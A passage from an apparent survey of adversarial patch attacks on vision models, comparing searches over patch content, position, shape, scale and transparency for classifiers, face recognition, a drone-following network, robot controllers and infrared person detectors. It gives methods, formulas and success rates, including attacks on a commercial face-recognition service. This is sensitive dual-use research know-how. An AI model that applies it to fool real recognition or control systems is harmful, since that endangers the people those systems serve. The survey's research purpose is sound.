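A random position is a weak opponent, however, because it also leaves the content less specialised. A fixed position removes that handicap.

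Li and Ji compared fixed patch positions with positions chosen for each image, using 2% patches on faces. They measured the success rate with the patch fixed at each position on a five-by-five grid. The best positions were around the eyes, and the highest rate was 73.9%. The generator that chose a position for each image reached 76.4%.

This is the fairest test of position in these experiments, because the patch size and the type of generator stay the same. A badly chosen fixed position can lower the success rate by dozens of points, but choosing a new position for every face raises it only 2.5 points above the rate for the best fixed position. That difference is about 12 of the 470 test images, and with so few images each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points.

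On these faces, the joint search helps mainly by finding a region that works for almost everyone. It finds that region in one training run, whereas an attacker using the grid has to try 25 positions. Faces suit a fixed position unusually well because cropping leaves the eyes in much the same place in every picture. Objects in ImageNet photographs vary far more in position and shape, so choosing a position for each image may help more there, but Li and Ji ran the grid only on faces.

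### Simultaneous and split searches on a drone

Hanfeld and colleagues attacked PULP-Frontnet, a small network that lets a drone follow a person. The network takes a 160 by 96 pixel camera image and estimates the person's position and orientation relative to the drone. This task is regression, meaning the network outputs numbers instead of choosing a class, so the attack has no success rate in the usual sense. Hanfeld and colleagues instead measured a loss, the distance between the network's output and the false position they wanted. A lower loss means a better attack.

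The experiments optimised one pattern for two false positions, one metre to either side of the drone's line of sight, with a separate placement for each. The simultaneous search updates the pattern and both placements in the same gradient step. The split search improves the pattern with the placements fixed, then the placements with the pattern fixed. It also uses random restarts for the placement search and keeps the best result.

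The hybrid of the simultaneous and split searches had a loss 42% below that of the simultaneous search but only 4% below that of the split search, so the split search's loss was about 40% below the simultaneous search's. Nearly all of the hybrid's advantage over the simultaneous search therefore came from something it shared with the split search, most likely the restarts. The restarts found better placements only in the first few rounds, so stopping them early could save much of the extra running time.

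Hanfeld and colleagues found that the best method depended on the starting pattern. The hybrid did best with two patterns, the split search with two and the simultaneous search with one. The best loss also varied about fourfold, from 0.024 for one photograph of a face to 0.099 for a plain white patch. The starting pattern can thus matter as much as the search method.

The follow-up study, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, found smaller differences between the methods. It optimised several patches together, added more than 2,000 images and distorted the patches at random to imitate movement in flight. The hybrid's loss was only 14% lower than the simultaneous search's and 0.5% lower than the split search's, and it took ten times as long to run as the simultaneous search. The researchers therefore preferred the simultaneous search.

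The experiments also included attacks on the quantised network, a version with rounded numbers that runs on the drone. The table gives the average loss on that version for patches optimised on either network. The fixed search keeps its random initial placements throughout.

| Network used for optimisation | Fixed | Simultaneous | Split | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.401 | 0.052 | 0.192 | 0.053 |
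| Quantised | 0.162 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

When the researchers optimised directly on the quantised network, the three searches that moved the patch reached losses within 0.005 of each other. The standard deviations between runs were larger, at 0.012 to 0.024, so the simultaneous search's lowest loss is weak evidence that it works better. All three had a loss about 70% below that of the fixed search.

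That large gain partly reflects the task. The same pattern has to produce two different outputs, and the attacker changes only its placement between them. If the two fixed placements are close together, the network receives almost the same image for both targets and cannot give two very different answers. A patch that only has to make a classifier wrong does not have this problem. Differences in patch size may also have contributed to the gain. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much someone attacking a classifier would gain.

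*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked another kind of robot controller, world action models, which control a robot by learning how a scene will change as the robot moves. The attack had full access to the image encoder but not to the part that chooses the actions. It optimised only the content of an 81 by 81 pixel patch, which was fixed in the upper-left corner of the main camera's view and covered about 6.5% of the input. One controller's success rate on 40 simulated tasks fell from 97.65% to 0%, so a search for a better position could not have lowered it further. A patch of random pixels in the same corner left the success rate at 81.45%, so covering the corner caused only a small part of the damage.

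Lu and colleagues traced the damage to a layer in which every position can use information from every other. Less than 1% of the change in the network's internal values lay outside the patch area before that layer, and about 71% did after it. For the random patch, the share stayed below 1%. This agrees with the flat position maps of vision transformers, since a patch in a corner may work as well as one anywhere else if attention can carry its effect across the whole scene.

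### Positions that hide the patch

Success is not the only reason to choose a position. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, looked for places where a patch could change a classifier's answer without a person noticing it. Their two-stage search scores every position before it optimises any content:

G(i, j) = Σ J / S

The sum runs over the pixels that a patch at (i, j) would cover. J is the Grad-CAM value, which is high where the image supports the true class. S measures how easily a person would notice a change. It is roughly 1 divided by the local variation in pixel values, so dividing J by S is roughly the same as multiplying J by that variation. A smooth area with J = 0.8 and a variation of 0.01 scores 0.008 per pixel, while a textured area with J = 0.3 and a variation of 0.1 scores 0.03. The search therefore ranks the textured area higher, although the smooth area matters more to the classifier.

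Dutta and Zhang measure variation in the horizontal and vertical directions and use the smaller value. A straight horizontal or vertical edge varies strongly in only one direction, so it gets a low score. This keeps the patch off these edges, where people notice changes easily.

The second stage starts from the image's own pixels and lowers the loss on the target class, with a penalty for visible changes. Each update changes the brightness of pixels while aiming to preserve their basic colour, and makes larger changes in textured areas. The search stops when the model gives the target class a probability of 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. It can restart up to three times, each time with a new step size.

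With patches of 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of the image, the attack made four ImageNet classifiers label 99.1% to 99.6% of 1,000 images as "toaster". LaVAN reached 93.6% to 100% and had the higher rate on three of the four models. The results do not show that choosing the patch's position raised the success rate, and with patches this large it could hardly have done so. The attack's advantage was that its patches looked more like the original image. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of the patched area to the original on ResNet-50 was 0.94, compared with 0.01 for LaVAN. In a test with 28 people, participants picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a rival attack that limited the change to each pixel.

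Li and Ji's generator did worse in this comparison, with success rates of 83.7% to 93.7%. But Dutta and Zhang had set the generator's blending weight to 0.4 to make the patches less visible, so these figures do not show how well it would work with opaque patches.

Position can matter more when patches are smaller. On Swin Transformer Base, Dutta and Zhang's attack succeeded 99.4% of the time with patches covering 14% of the image, 90.7% at 4% and 72.2% at 2%. Their appendix varies the patch size, the visibility penalty, the update rule and the number of steps, but does not repeat the attack at random or central positions. Kazoom and colleagues compared such positions with those chosen using Grad-CAM and concluded that Grad-CAM guidance significantly improved success, although in one of their tests it barely beat placing the patch at the centre of the image.

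The attack is also relevant to Brown and colleagues' proposal that a patch works by being the most salient thing in the image. Dutta and Zhang ran Grad-CAM again on the attacked images and found that its highest point lay outside the patch in 70% of cases on average, from 54% on ResNet-50 to 81% on Swin Transformer Base. A patch can therefore change the model's answer without containing that point. But a random point would fall outside a patch of this size 86% of the time, so the highest point was still inside the patch about twice as often as expected by chance. Some of that excess may come from the placement rule, which favours areas where Grad-CAM was already high before the attack.

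## Experiments limited to querying the model

In a black-box attack, each image the attacker submits to the model is a query, and most of the experiments below cap the number of queries per attacked image. This cap makes the size of the search matter much more than it does when the attacker has full access to the model.

A colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 has 1,200 pixel values. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient of the loss for all of them in one backward pass. Without a copy, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly in turn and recording the score, which takes 1,201 queries for one gradient step. A typical limit of 10,000 queries allows eight such steps. The patch also has 42,025 possible positions, so 10,000 queries would not be enough to test even one finished pattern at every position.

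Query-limited attacks need a smaller search. Some restrict the content to a few colours or to ready-made textures, and others take gradients from a surrogate model. These shortcuts affect the results so strongly that they can easily hide how much position contributes.

### Five numbers for one pixel

The smallest possible patch is a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes it with five numbers: its two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. On a 32 by 32 image, these have about 17 billion possible combinations, too many to test, but the search involves only five variables.

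Su and colleagues used an evolutionary method called differential evolution. Their search starts with 400 random candidates and runs for up to 100 generations. Each generation produces 400 children, and a child replaces its parent if it scores better. In the usual form of the method, a child equals one candidate plus a fraction, here 0.5, of the difference between two others. Suppose one candidate is in column 10 with a red value of 200, and two others are in columns 14 and 6 with red values of 100 and 60. The child is then in column 14 with a red value of 220, so position and colour change in the same step.

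Changing one pixel made three networks misclassify 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the CIFAR10 images they had originally classified correctly. The paper's better-known rates of 64% to 73% come from a test on a noisier version of the dataset, and that test included images the networks had already misclassified. The attack fooled AlexNet, an early classifier, on 16% of 150 ImageNet photographs.

Even with five variables, the search took 12,400 to 25,600 queries per image on average. The ImageNet figure is partly due to the stopping rule, which continued the search until the true class's probability fell below 5%, even if the model's prediction had already changed.

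Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random guessing on the noisier images. Guessing fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of images, against 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% for differential evolution. The size of this advantage is uncertain because they describe the baseline inconsistently, first as 100 random changes per image and elsewhere as 80,000 evaluations, the same number as differential evolution. If guessing had only 100 attempts, much of the gap could come from the number of attempts. Either way, many combinations of pixel and colour evidently fooled the first two networks.

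In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) took one-pixel changes that had fooled a network and applied the same colours at other pixels. On a ResNet, the change still worked 3.1% of the time at a random pixel and 31.3% of the time at one of the eight adjacent pixels. On LeNet, a much smaller network, the rates were 4.9% and 33.1%. Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness lies in small regions that the network's filters process together, not in single pixels. Since the colours stayed the same, the drop in success is due to position alone. But the search had chosen each colour for its original pixel, and a different colour might have worked at many of the pixels where the original failed.

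Differential evolution can also optimise larger perturbations. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it to attack models that combine images with text, and compares perturbing scattered pixels with perturbing connected ones.

### A dictionary of textures

A patch covering 4% of a 224 by 224 image has about 6,000 colour values. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, avoided searching over these values by preparing textures in advance. They ran ImageNet training photographs through the VGG19 classifier and used Grad-CAM to keep the parts that supported each class. From VGG19's features they computed statistics that describe an area's texture regardless of its layout. They grouped these statistics into 30 clusters per class and generated a picture for each cluster, producing a dictionary of 30,000 textures.

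For each patch, a small network then makes five choices in sequence. Two are the patch's coordinates in the image, one is the texture, and two are the coordinates of the piece to cut from that texture. The target model's score serves as the reward, and policy gradient makes successful sequences more likely. If one patch does not fool the model, the program leaves it in place and trains a new network to add another.

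With up to eight patches of 2% each, the attack cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%. It used 983 queries and covered 3.1% of the image on average. In targeted attacks with up to ten patches of 4%, the model predicted the chosen class for 99.7% of images. These attacks used 8,643 queries and covered 10% of the image.

Yang and colleagues also tested the attack with the same textures and positions but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler sampling method. The targeted success rate was practically the same, at 99.8%, but the number of queries rose to 14,345. The texture dictionary therefore explains most of the success, and reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of queries.

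They also tested placement without any pattern by optimising only the positions and shapes of three plain grey rectangles. The rectangles covered 6.6% of the image on average and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. In targeted attacks, however, they produced the chosen class on only 25.9% of images, even when the search could also choose their colours.

### Random changes to content and position

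Patch-RS, the patch attack in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), makes one random change at a time, queries the model and keeps the change only if the attacker's score improves. It uses neither surrogate models nor ready-made textures.

The search recolours a random square within the patch four times in a row, then moves the whole patch on the fifth change. A move can initially be as long as three quarters of the image's width, but this limit shrinks steadily to zero, so the search later refines the content at an almost fixed position. Recolouring draws from only eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white, so the search skips most possible patterns.

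Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS with PatchAttack, limited to one patch, and with a version of Rao and colleagues' alternating search that estimates the gradient from queries. They used 500 ImageNet images, a single 20 by 20 patch and 10,000 queries. The last row gives results for the original white-box version of the alternating search.

| Attack | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet | Mean queries, VGG | Mean queries, ResNet |
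|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating search, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 5,879 | 6,870 |
| PatchAttack, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% | 6,085 | 5,722 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 2,160 | 2,808 |
| Alternating search, true gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | – | – |

The query version of the alternating search had a success rate about 42 percentage points lower than the white-box version on both networks. Each of its steps takes 11 queries, ten to estimate the gradient and one to test a move, so the budget allows about 900 steps, close to the white-box version's 1,000. The query version also tested one direction per step instead of four, but most of the difference probably comes from its rough gradient estimates.

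On ResNet, Patch-RS came within 3 points of the white-box attack, which had full access to the model. This may be because Patch-RS can move the patch across the image early in its search, while the white-box attack moved it only five pixels at a time and could get stuck in a poor area. The white-box attack's gradients would then partly make up for its worse search over positions. Running the white-box attack from several starting positions would test this.

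Patch-RS alternates between changing a patch's content and changing its position, while PatchAttack chooses both in one sequence. Patch-RS did far better, but this doesn't establish that alternating is the better method, because PatchAttack can use only the content in its dictionary and was built to place several patches. The comparison does show that flexible content can matter more than the order of the updates.

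The extended version of *Sparse-RS* (2020) reports what happens when the search divides its queries differently.

| Moves to content changes | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| 1 to 9 | 87.5% | 78.4% |

Spending most queries on moves makes the attack less effective, but the success rate is nearly the same whether half the queries or a tenth of them are moves. A few hundred well-spread moves may therefore provide most of the benefit of searching for a position. The table has no row for zero moves, so it does not show how large that benefit is.

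The closest substitute for a fixed-position patch of equal size is an attack on the image's border. With a frame two pixels wide and the same query limit, a version of the search fooled VGG on 90.2% of images and ResNet on 94.0%. The frame's position is fixed and it leaves the middle of the image untouched, but it is an imperfect substitute because it covers 3.5% of the image, more than four times the area of the patch.

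### Circles and simulated annealing

In *CamoPatch* (2023), Williams and Li aim to make patches that blend into the image. They build each 40 by 40 patch from 100 overlapping circles on a black square. Seven numbers describe each circle's centre, radius, colour and transparency, so the content has 700 variables instead of 4,800 pixel values. The circles partly show through one another, but the finished patch is opaque.

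The content search adds random noise to the circles' numbers and keeps the better of the old and new versions. Once a patch fools the model, the search selects for versions that look more like the area they cover. After every four content changes, the attack tries a random new position for the patch.

The search chooses between positions using simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum. It accepts a position that worsens the attacker's score by d with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T is 300 divided by the number of steps so far. A position that is worse by 0.3 has a 37% chance of being accepted at step 1,000, when the temperature is 0.3, and a chance of about 0.005% at step 10,000.

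With 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 90.3% of images for VGG-16, 90.0% for ResNet-50 and 92.0% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Patch-RS reached 93.2%, 84.1% and 81.0% on the same models. When Williams and Li removed the annealing, so that the search accepted only better positions, the success rate stayed at 90.0% on ResNet-50 and changed by 0.3 points on VGG-16. On two adversarially trained networks, annealing raised the success rate by 4 points.

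The 6-point lead over Patch-RS on ResNet-50 therefore did not come from annealing. The most likely cause is the circles. On ordinary networks, simple random moves seem to find good enough positions. Local optima may be a greater obstacle on the adversarially trained networks, where fewer positions may work.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) divides the image into cells and uses a contextual bandit to choose where to put the patch with fewer queries. A contextual bandit is a simple learning method that balances trying new options against repeating successful ones.

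### Surrogate gradients guided by queries

Wei and colleagues reduced the search further in their 2022 study of face recognition. Their patch measures 25 by 30 pixels and has 2,250 colour values, but the search never changes these directly. It chooses a position and a few settings, and an attack on surrogate models then produces the pattern. For each face, it works as follows:

1. An untrained network takes the face image and produces one map per surrogate, each the size of the image. Averaging the maps, after converting each into probabilities, gives a probability for every position. The program sets this to zero over the eyes, mouth and other protected features.
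2. The average value of each map determines how much weight its surrogate gets. A further layer gives probabilities for 20 step sizes, from 0.01 to 0.20.
3. The program draws five sets of choices, each with a position, surrogate weights and a step size.
4. For each set, it optimises a pattern at the chosen position with 150 gradient steps on the weighted surrogates.
5. It pastes each pattern on the face and queries the target model. In an untargeted attack, the reward is 1 minus the target's confidence in the true identity.
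6. Policy gradient updates the network to make choices with high rewards more likely. The process repeats for up to 50 rounds and stops once the attack succeeds.

The attack therefore makes at most 250 queries per face. It needs much more computation on the surrogate models, because it runs 150 gradient steps on up to four of them before each query.

Wei and colleagues compared this method with five others. GenAP and ZO-AdaMM optimise content at a fixed position; GenAP uses surrogate models, while ZO-AdaMM uses gradients estimated from queries. The sticker search changes only the position of a fixed pattern. The other two are PatchAttack and Rao and colleagues' alternating search, which also uses estimated gradients. The table gives untargeted success rates and the average number of queries for FaceNet.

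| Method | Surrogate gradients | FaceNet | Queries on FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only, GenAP | Yes | 58.5% | 0 | 57.0% | 56.5% |
| Content only, ZO-AdaMM | No | 65.8% | 1,972 | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| Position only, fixed sticker | No | 48.8% | 408 | 35.4% | 42.9% |
| Alternating search | No | 76.8% | 1,105 | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| PatchAttack | No | 94.5% | 1,204 | 65.4% | 61.4% |
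| Joint method | Yes | 96.7% | 11 | 72.1% | 62.5% |

The joint method had the highest success rate on all three models and in the three targeted comparisons. On a commercial face-recognition service, it succeeded on 52.2% of faces with an average of 46 queries. Wei and colleagues conclude that optimising content and position together is better than optimising them separately.

### The contribution of the surrogates

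The low query count is largely due to the surrogates. The alternating search and ZO-AdaMM use most of their queries to estimate gradients, while the joint method computes gradients on other face models without querying the target. GenAP also relies on surrogates, and with no queries and no search for a position, it beat ZO-AdaMM on ArcFace50 and CosFace50 and narrowly beat the alternating search on CosFace50.

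An average of eleven queries is too few for the network to learn much, since it starts from random settings on every face. Eleven queries make about two rounds of five, so in a typical success on FaceNet the network had received only one or two updates. The patterns from the surrogates probably transferred so well that a few attempts at different positions were enough. The average excludes faces on which the attack failed, which would have used many more queries.

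Wei and colleagues' tests with fewer surrogates support this explanation. With a single surrogate, the joint method fooled FaceNet on 85.0% to 89.4% of faces, depending on the surrogate, compared with 94.5% for PatchAttack. When FaceNet was the only surrogate, the joint method fooled ArcFace50 on 16.9% of faces and CosFace50 on 11.5%. It searched positions the same way in all these tests, so the large differences came from how well the surrogates matched the target.

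Even with three surrogates, the margin over PatchAttack is small, at 2.1 points on FaceNet, 6.7 on ArcFace50 and 1.1 on CosFace50. For each image, PatchAttack chooses the texture and position in one sequence and scores them together, so it is a joint search over a restricted set of patterns. Wei and colleagues call it a two-step method because its textures exist before the attack begins, and they attribute the margin to simultaneous optimisation. But PatchAttack's high success rate supports joint optimisation more than a contrast between simultaneous and two-step methods.

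The joint method first draws a position and then makes new content for it, so "simultaneous" describes it poorly. It still has an advantage over alternating search, because it compares positions by how well they work with suitable content and can therefore avoid the problem in the earlier two-by-two example. An alternating search judges a new position with content made for the old one, which is a serious handicap if finished patterns work only near their original position, as Wei and colleagues found when they swept them across the face. Surrogates make the joint method's comparison practical, because making new content through queries alone could take thousands of queries for every position.

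### Isolating position

Wei and colleagues also tested their method with the surrogate weights equal and the step size fixed at 0.1, so that the network learned only the position. This version succeeded on 69.8% of faces on average. Learning the weights as well improved the result greatly, and learning the step size improved it a little more.

They label this version "position", but its content changes too. Each time the network draws a new position, the program runs another 150 gradient steps to make a new pattern there. The 69.8% success rate therefore comes from a joint search with a less well-tuned source of content. Comparing it with the sticker search's much lower rates would mix the effect of position with the effect of replacing an ordinary sticker with an optimised pattern.

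Another of their experiments comes closer, using the joint method's result as the starting point for ZO-AdaMM, which then refined the content at that position. On FaceNet, this raised ZO-AdaMM's untargeted success from 65.8% to 97.7% and cut its average queries from 1,972 to 834. However, the starting point supplied both a good position and a good pattern, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Starting ZO-AdaMM at the chosen position with random content would show how much the position contributes, and starting it at a random position with a pattern made on the surrogates would show how much the pattern does.

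A full test would change only the rule for choosing the position, and keep the same surrogates, weights, 150 gradient steps and number of queries. One version would keep the patch at a single random position on each face. A second would draw a new random position for every query, and a third would learn the position as Wei and colleagues do. If drawing new positions did much better than keeping one, the benefit would come from trying several positions. If learning did no better than drawing at random, the network would not be improving the search for a position.

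The test should also include a strong fixed position as a baseline. Wei and colleagues found that 43% of patches against FaceNet, 58% against ArcFace50 and 54% against CosFace50 ended up between the eyebrows. An attacker could put every patch there and use the queries to try different surrogate weights and step sizes. In Li and Ji's white-box experiment on faces, choosing a position for each image gained only 2.5 points over the best fixed one, and the gain here could be just as small. The fixed position would have to come from a separate set of faces, so that the test results did not influence the baseline.

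## Experiments that also vary rotation, scale, shape, number and transparency

Besides content and position, an attacker can choose a patch's rotation, scale, outline and transparency, or split it into several pieces. As with position, adding one of these variables to a search never lowers the best possible score, but it may not raise it, because changing the content can already have the same effect as changing some of these variables.

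Rotating a square patch by 90 degrees produces another square of pixels in the same place, so an attacker who can set every pixel freely could make the same pattern without rotation. The same is true of a round patch at any angle, apart from slight blurring. Rotating a square patch by other angles changes which pixels it covers near its corners, which amounts to a small change of outline. Rotation therefore matters mainly when something restricts the content, as with a shop-bought sticker or a printed pattern that has to work in many scenes.

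### Rotation and scale of universal patches

Fendley and colleagues tested rotation and scale separately, using universal patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet50. For rotation, they trained some patches over a narrow range of angles and others over wider ranges, then tested them all over a full turn. A wider training range lowered the peak success rate but raised the average. They suggest that parts of the pattern compete with each other at particular angles, so training over many angles produces a compromise. An attacker who controls the angle would do better to train over a narrow range and place the patch at an angle within it. Yakura and colleagues found the same trade-off for position.

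Scale had the largest effect of the transformations that Fendley and colleagues studied. Attack success fell sharply once the patch's side was less than about 30% of the image's side, or 9% of the image's area. Patches trained at large sizes also worked better when shrunk than patches trained at small sizes did when enlarged. The researchers attribute this to resolution, because a large patch depends less on individual pixels and its pattern can survive shrinking.

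A search that also optimises scale will tend to use the largest patch allowed, so a smaller fixed patch is an unfair baseline.

### Semi-transparent patches of equal total opacity

When an attacker can set the content freely for one image, transparency is useful only if visibility has a cost. Fendley and colleagues added such a cost. They gave every pixel of the patch its own opacity between 0 and 1, stored these values in a mask M, and optimised the mask and the content together to minimise

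CE + γ·PO(M)²

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the target class. PO, called obtrusiveness, is the average of the mask's values. The weight γ starts high, so the search first makes the patch faint. Each time the loss stays low for several steps, γ drops, and the search can make the patch more visible where that helps.

These patches had sides between 40% and 50% of the image's side. Fendley and colleagues compared each one with a smaller, opaque patch of equal total opacity. For example, a patch with a side of 45% covers about 20% of the image. If its average opacity is 0.25, its opaque counterpart covers about 5% of the image and has a side of 22.5%. (As printed, the formula for PO gives every opaque patch a score of 1 whatever its size, so the comparison only makes sense if both totals refer to the same area.)

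The researchers tested both kinds of patch at random positions on the same 512 new images. The semi-transparent patches did better than the opaque ones, both overall and for easy, medium and hard target classes separately. The semi-transparent patches were trained for 1,200 steps and the opaque ones for 500, but both had converged by the end of training.

The gain may come more from the choice of pixels than from transparency. In a simple model, each pixel i adds M_i·g_i to the attacker's score, where M_i is the pixel's opacity and g_i is what it would add if it were opaque and had the best colour. The penalty depends only on the sum of the opacities. If three pixels have g values of 5, 3 and 1 and the total opacity is 1.5, spreading the opacity evenly gives 0.5 × (5 + 3 + 1) = 4.5. Making the first pixel opaque and the second half-opaque gives 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, the highest possible score. In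 this model, the attacker should make the most useful pixels opaque and leave the others uncovered, so at most one pixel ends up partly transparent.

A real network's response is not a simple sum, and many faint changes may do more than a few strong ones. An experimenter could check this by repeating the test with masks of only 0 and 1 and the same total opacity. If those patches did as well, the semi-transparent patches' success would be due to their irregular shape. Fendley and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not linked PO to what people notice.

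### Watermarks with a fixed design

*Adv-watermark* (2020) describes an attack that keeps the content fixed and searches for a position and a transparency. The content is an ordinary visible watermark, like those used to show who owns a picture, so a viewer may see it without suspecting an attack.

If w is the watermark's value at a pixel, x the original value and α the blending weight, the new value is

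x′ = x + α·(w − x)

A white watermark over a pixel of value 0.5 gives 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1, and no value of α makes the pixel darker. Raising α moves the image along a straight line from the original towards the watermark. A classifier may misclassify images on one stretch of that line but not further along it, so the most opaque watermark isn't always the most effective. This fits the finding in *Adv-watermark* that a given watermark fools a model only with a specific transparency at a specific position.

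The search has only three variables (two coordinates and α), so it can work from the model's scores alone. It uses Basin Hopping Evolution. The basin hopping part makes a random jump, searches locally for the nearest optimum and then accepts or rejects the result, while the evolutionary part keeps a population of candidates. The jumps help the search leave a poor region of the image, which a purely local search cannot do.

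An experimenter could measure how much varying transparency helps by running the same search with α fixed at the value that works best on a separate set of images. As with a fixed position, a badly chosen α would exaggerate the benefit of varying it.

### Masks chosen pixel by pixel

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, which can lie anywhere in the image. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, treat patch attacks as sparse attacks that have to follow a given structure. This view puts shape and number on one scale. For a single image and a fixed number of changed pixels, the best scores satisfy

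square patch ≤ any connected shape ≤ several separate pieces ≤ scattered pixels

because each option includes the ones before it. The inequality requires an equal number of pixels. In PatchAttack, by contrast, each additional patch also added area, so its success with up to eight patches does not measure the value of splitting a patch up. A fair test would divide the same area into one, two, four or eight pieces.

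The number of masks to search grows as their shape becomes less restricted. A 20 by 20 patch has tens of thousands of possible positions on a 224 by 224 image, but the number of ways to choose 400 scattered pixels from the same image has more than 1,000 digits.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) searches this space with gradients. It writes the perturbation δ as the product p ⊙ m, where p holds the values to add and m is a mask of zeros and ones with at most k ones. This mask has no useful gradient, so the method keeps a continuous version of it. At each step, it updates p and the continuous mask, then turns the continuous mask into zeros and ones by selecting the pixels with the highest scores.

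The two gradients depend on each other. For a loss L that the attacker wants to raise,

∇_p L = ∇_δ L ⊙ m
∂L/∂m_i = Σ_c (∂L/∂δ_ic)·p_ic

where c runs over the colour channels of pixel i. The first line means that a pixel outside the mask gets no update to its values. The second means that the mask judges each pixel by its current values, not by the best values it could have.

Suppose pixel A has a gradient of 2 and a current value of 0.1 in a single colour channel, while pixel B has a gradient of 1 and a value of 0.8. Their mask gradients are 0.2 and 0.8, so the mask update favours B. If A had a value of 0.8, its mask gradient would be 1.6. But A's value doesn't change while A is outside the mask, so the search may never reach that value. The alternating search in the two-by-two example got stuck for the same reason.

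One remedy is to use the continuous mask when updating the values. Pixels that aren't currently selected then receive a small gradient and can improve before the mask switches to them. *Sparse-PGD* also extends the method to structured perturbations, in which the changed pixels must form set patterns. These perturbations are closer to patches because the search chooses groups of pixels instead of single ones.

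### Irregular patches from an evolutionary search

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, jointly search for the patches' shape, location, number and content. The attack uses no gradients, so it needs only the model's scores.

An evolutionary search would struggle with this problem if it treated every pixel separately. A 224 by 224 colour image has 50,176 mask entries and 150,528 colour values, whereas the one-pixel attack used the same kind of search on five numbers. IMPACT therefore begins with a compact encoding, a shorter list of numbers from which the program can rebuild a mask and its content. The search then has two phases:

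1. Differential evolution combines existing candidates into new ones, changing the mask and the content in the same step.
2. An evolutionary strategy, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the better results, refines the content.

A separate algorithm merges nearby regions into connected, irregular patches. Because the search can place small regions anywhere, it might otherwise scatter them over the image, making the result hard to print and attach.

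The first phase changes the mask and the content together, so it can get past the point where an alternating search gets stuck in the two-by-two example. The second phase then uses its queries to refine details, as Patch-RS does late in its search.

The order of the phases still carries a risk. Masks are judged in the first phase using only the coarse content that the compact encoding can express, and the best mask for that content may not be the best for refined content. The risk is smaller than when positions are tested with a grey square, which has no pattern.

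Yang, Zuo and colleagues report that IMPACT significantly outperforms several earlier attacks, and they credit the joint search over all four factors. But IMPACT also has its own encoding and refinement stage, either of which could explain some of the lead. In *CamoPatch*, a new way of encoding the content probably explained most of the gain on a ResNet-50. The most direct test would start from a square patch at a good fixed position and let the search vary one more factor at a time, while keeping the encoding, refinement stage, covered area and number of queries the same.

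### Shape as the main variable in infrared images

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so the colours of a printed patch barely show up in the image. Attackers instead use pieces of heat-blocking material, which appear cold and dark. The perturbation's content is then roughly one number, the darkness of the piece, and most of the attack depends on the piece's shape and position. The usual target is a detector, which draws a box around each person and gives each box a confidence score. An attack succeeds if that score falls below a chosen threshold.

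*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) represents a patch's shape and location with a single mask that has one adjustable value per pixel. Gradient descent updates the mask to fool the detector. One penalty pushes the values towards 0 or 1, another pulls the covered pixels together, and a second mask confines the patch to the target object. The search needs no separate coordinates for location, because covering different pixels can change the shape, the location or both.

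Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, search the outline instead. They describe it as a point that travels around a closed curve as t goes from 0 to 2π:

F(t) = Σ c_k·e^{ikt}, with k from −K to K

The real part of F is the horizontal coordinate and the imaginary part is the vertical one. If c₁ = 3, c₋₁ = 1 and the rest are zero, then F(t) = 4·cos t + 2i·sin t, which is an ellipse 8 units wide and 4 high. The coefficient c₀ moves the whole curve, and coefficients with larger k add finer detail. With K = 6 there are 13 complex coefficients, or 26 ordinary numbers.

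To turn the outline into a mask, the program computes each pixel's winding number, which is the number of times the curve goes around it. For a curve that does not cross itself, this number is 0 outside and either 1 or −1 inside, depending on the curve's direction. The program approximates it with a sum over points on the curve and takes the absolute value, capped at 1. The sum changes smoothly as the curve moves, so the attacker can backpropagate the detector's gradient to the coefficients.

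This attack keeps the content fixed at the coldest value. The shape sits in a frame centred on the person, and changing c₀ can move it only slightly within that frame. Yong and colleagues varied the complexity of the outline and, separately, the size of the frame relative to the box around the person. The tables give the average drop in confidence for YOLOv3, a widely used detector.

| Highest term K, frame at 60% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
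|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

| Frame size, K = 6 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A more detailed outline helped a great deal up to K = 6 and much less after that. These results are among the clearest evidence that shape matters by itself, since the material and the frame stayed the same. However, the loss only discourages large shapes and doesn't fix their area, so a more flexible outline may have covered more of the person. Comparing shapes of equal area would remove this doubt.

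### Adding position to a shape search

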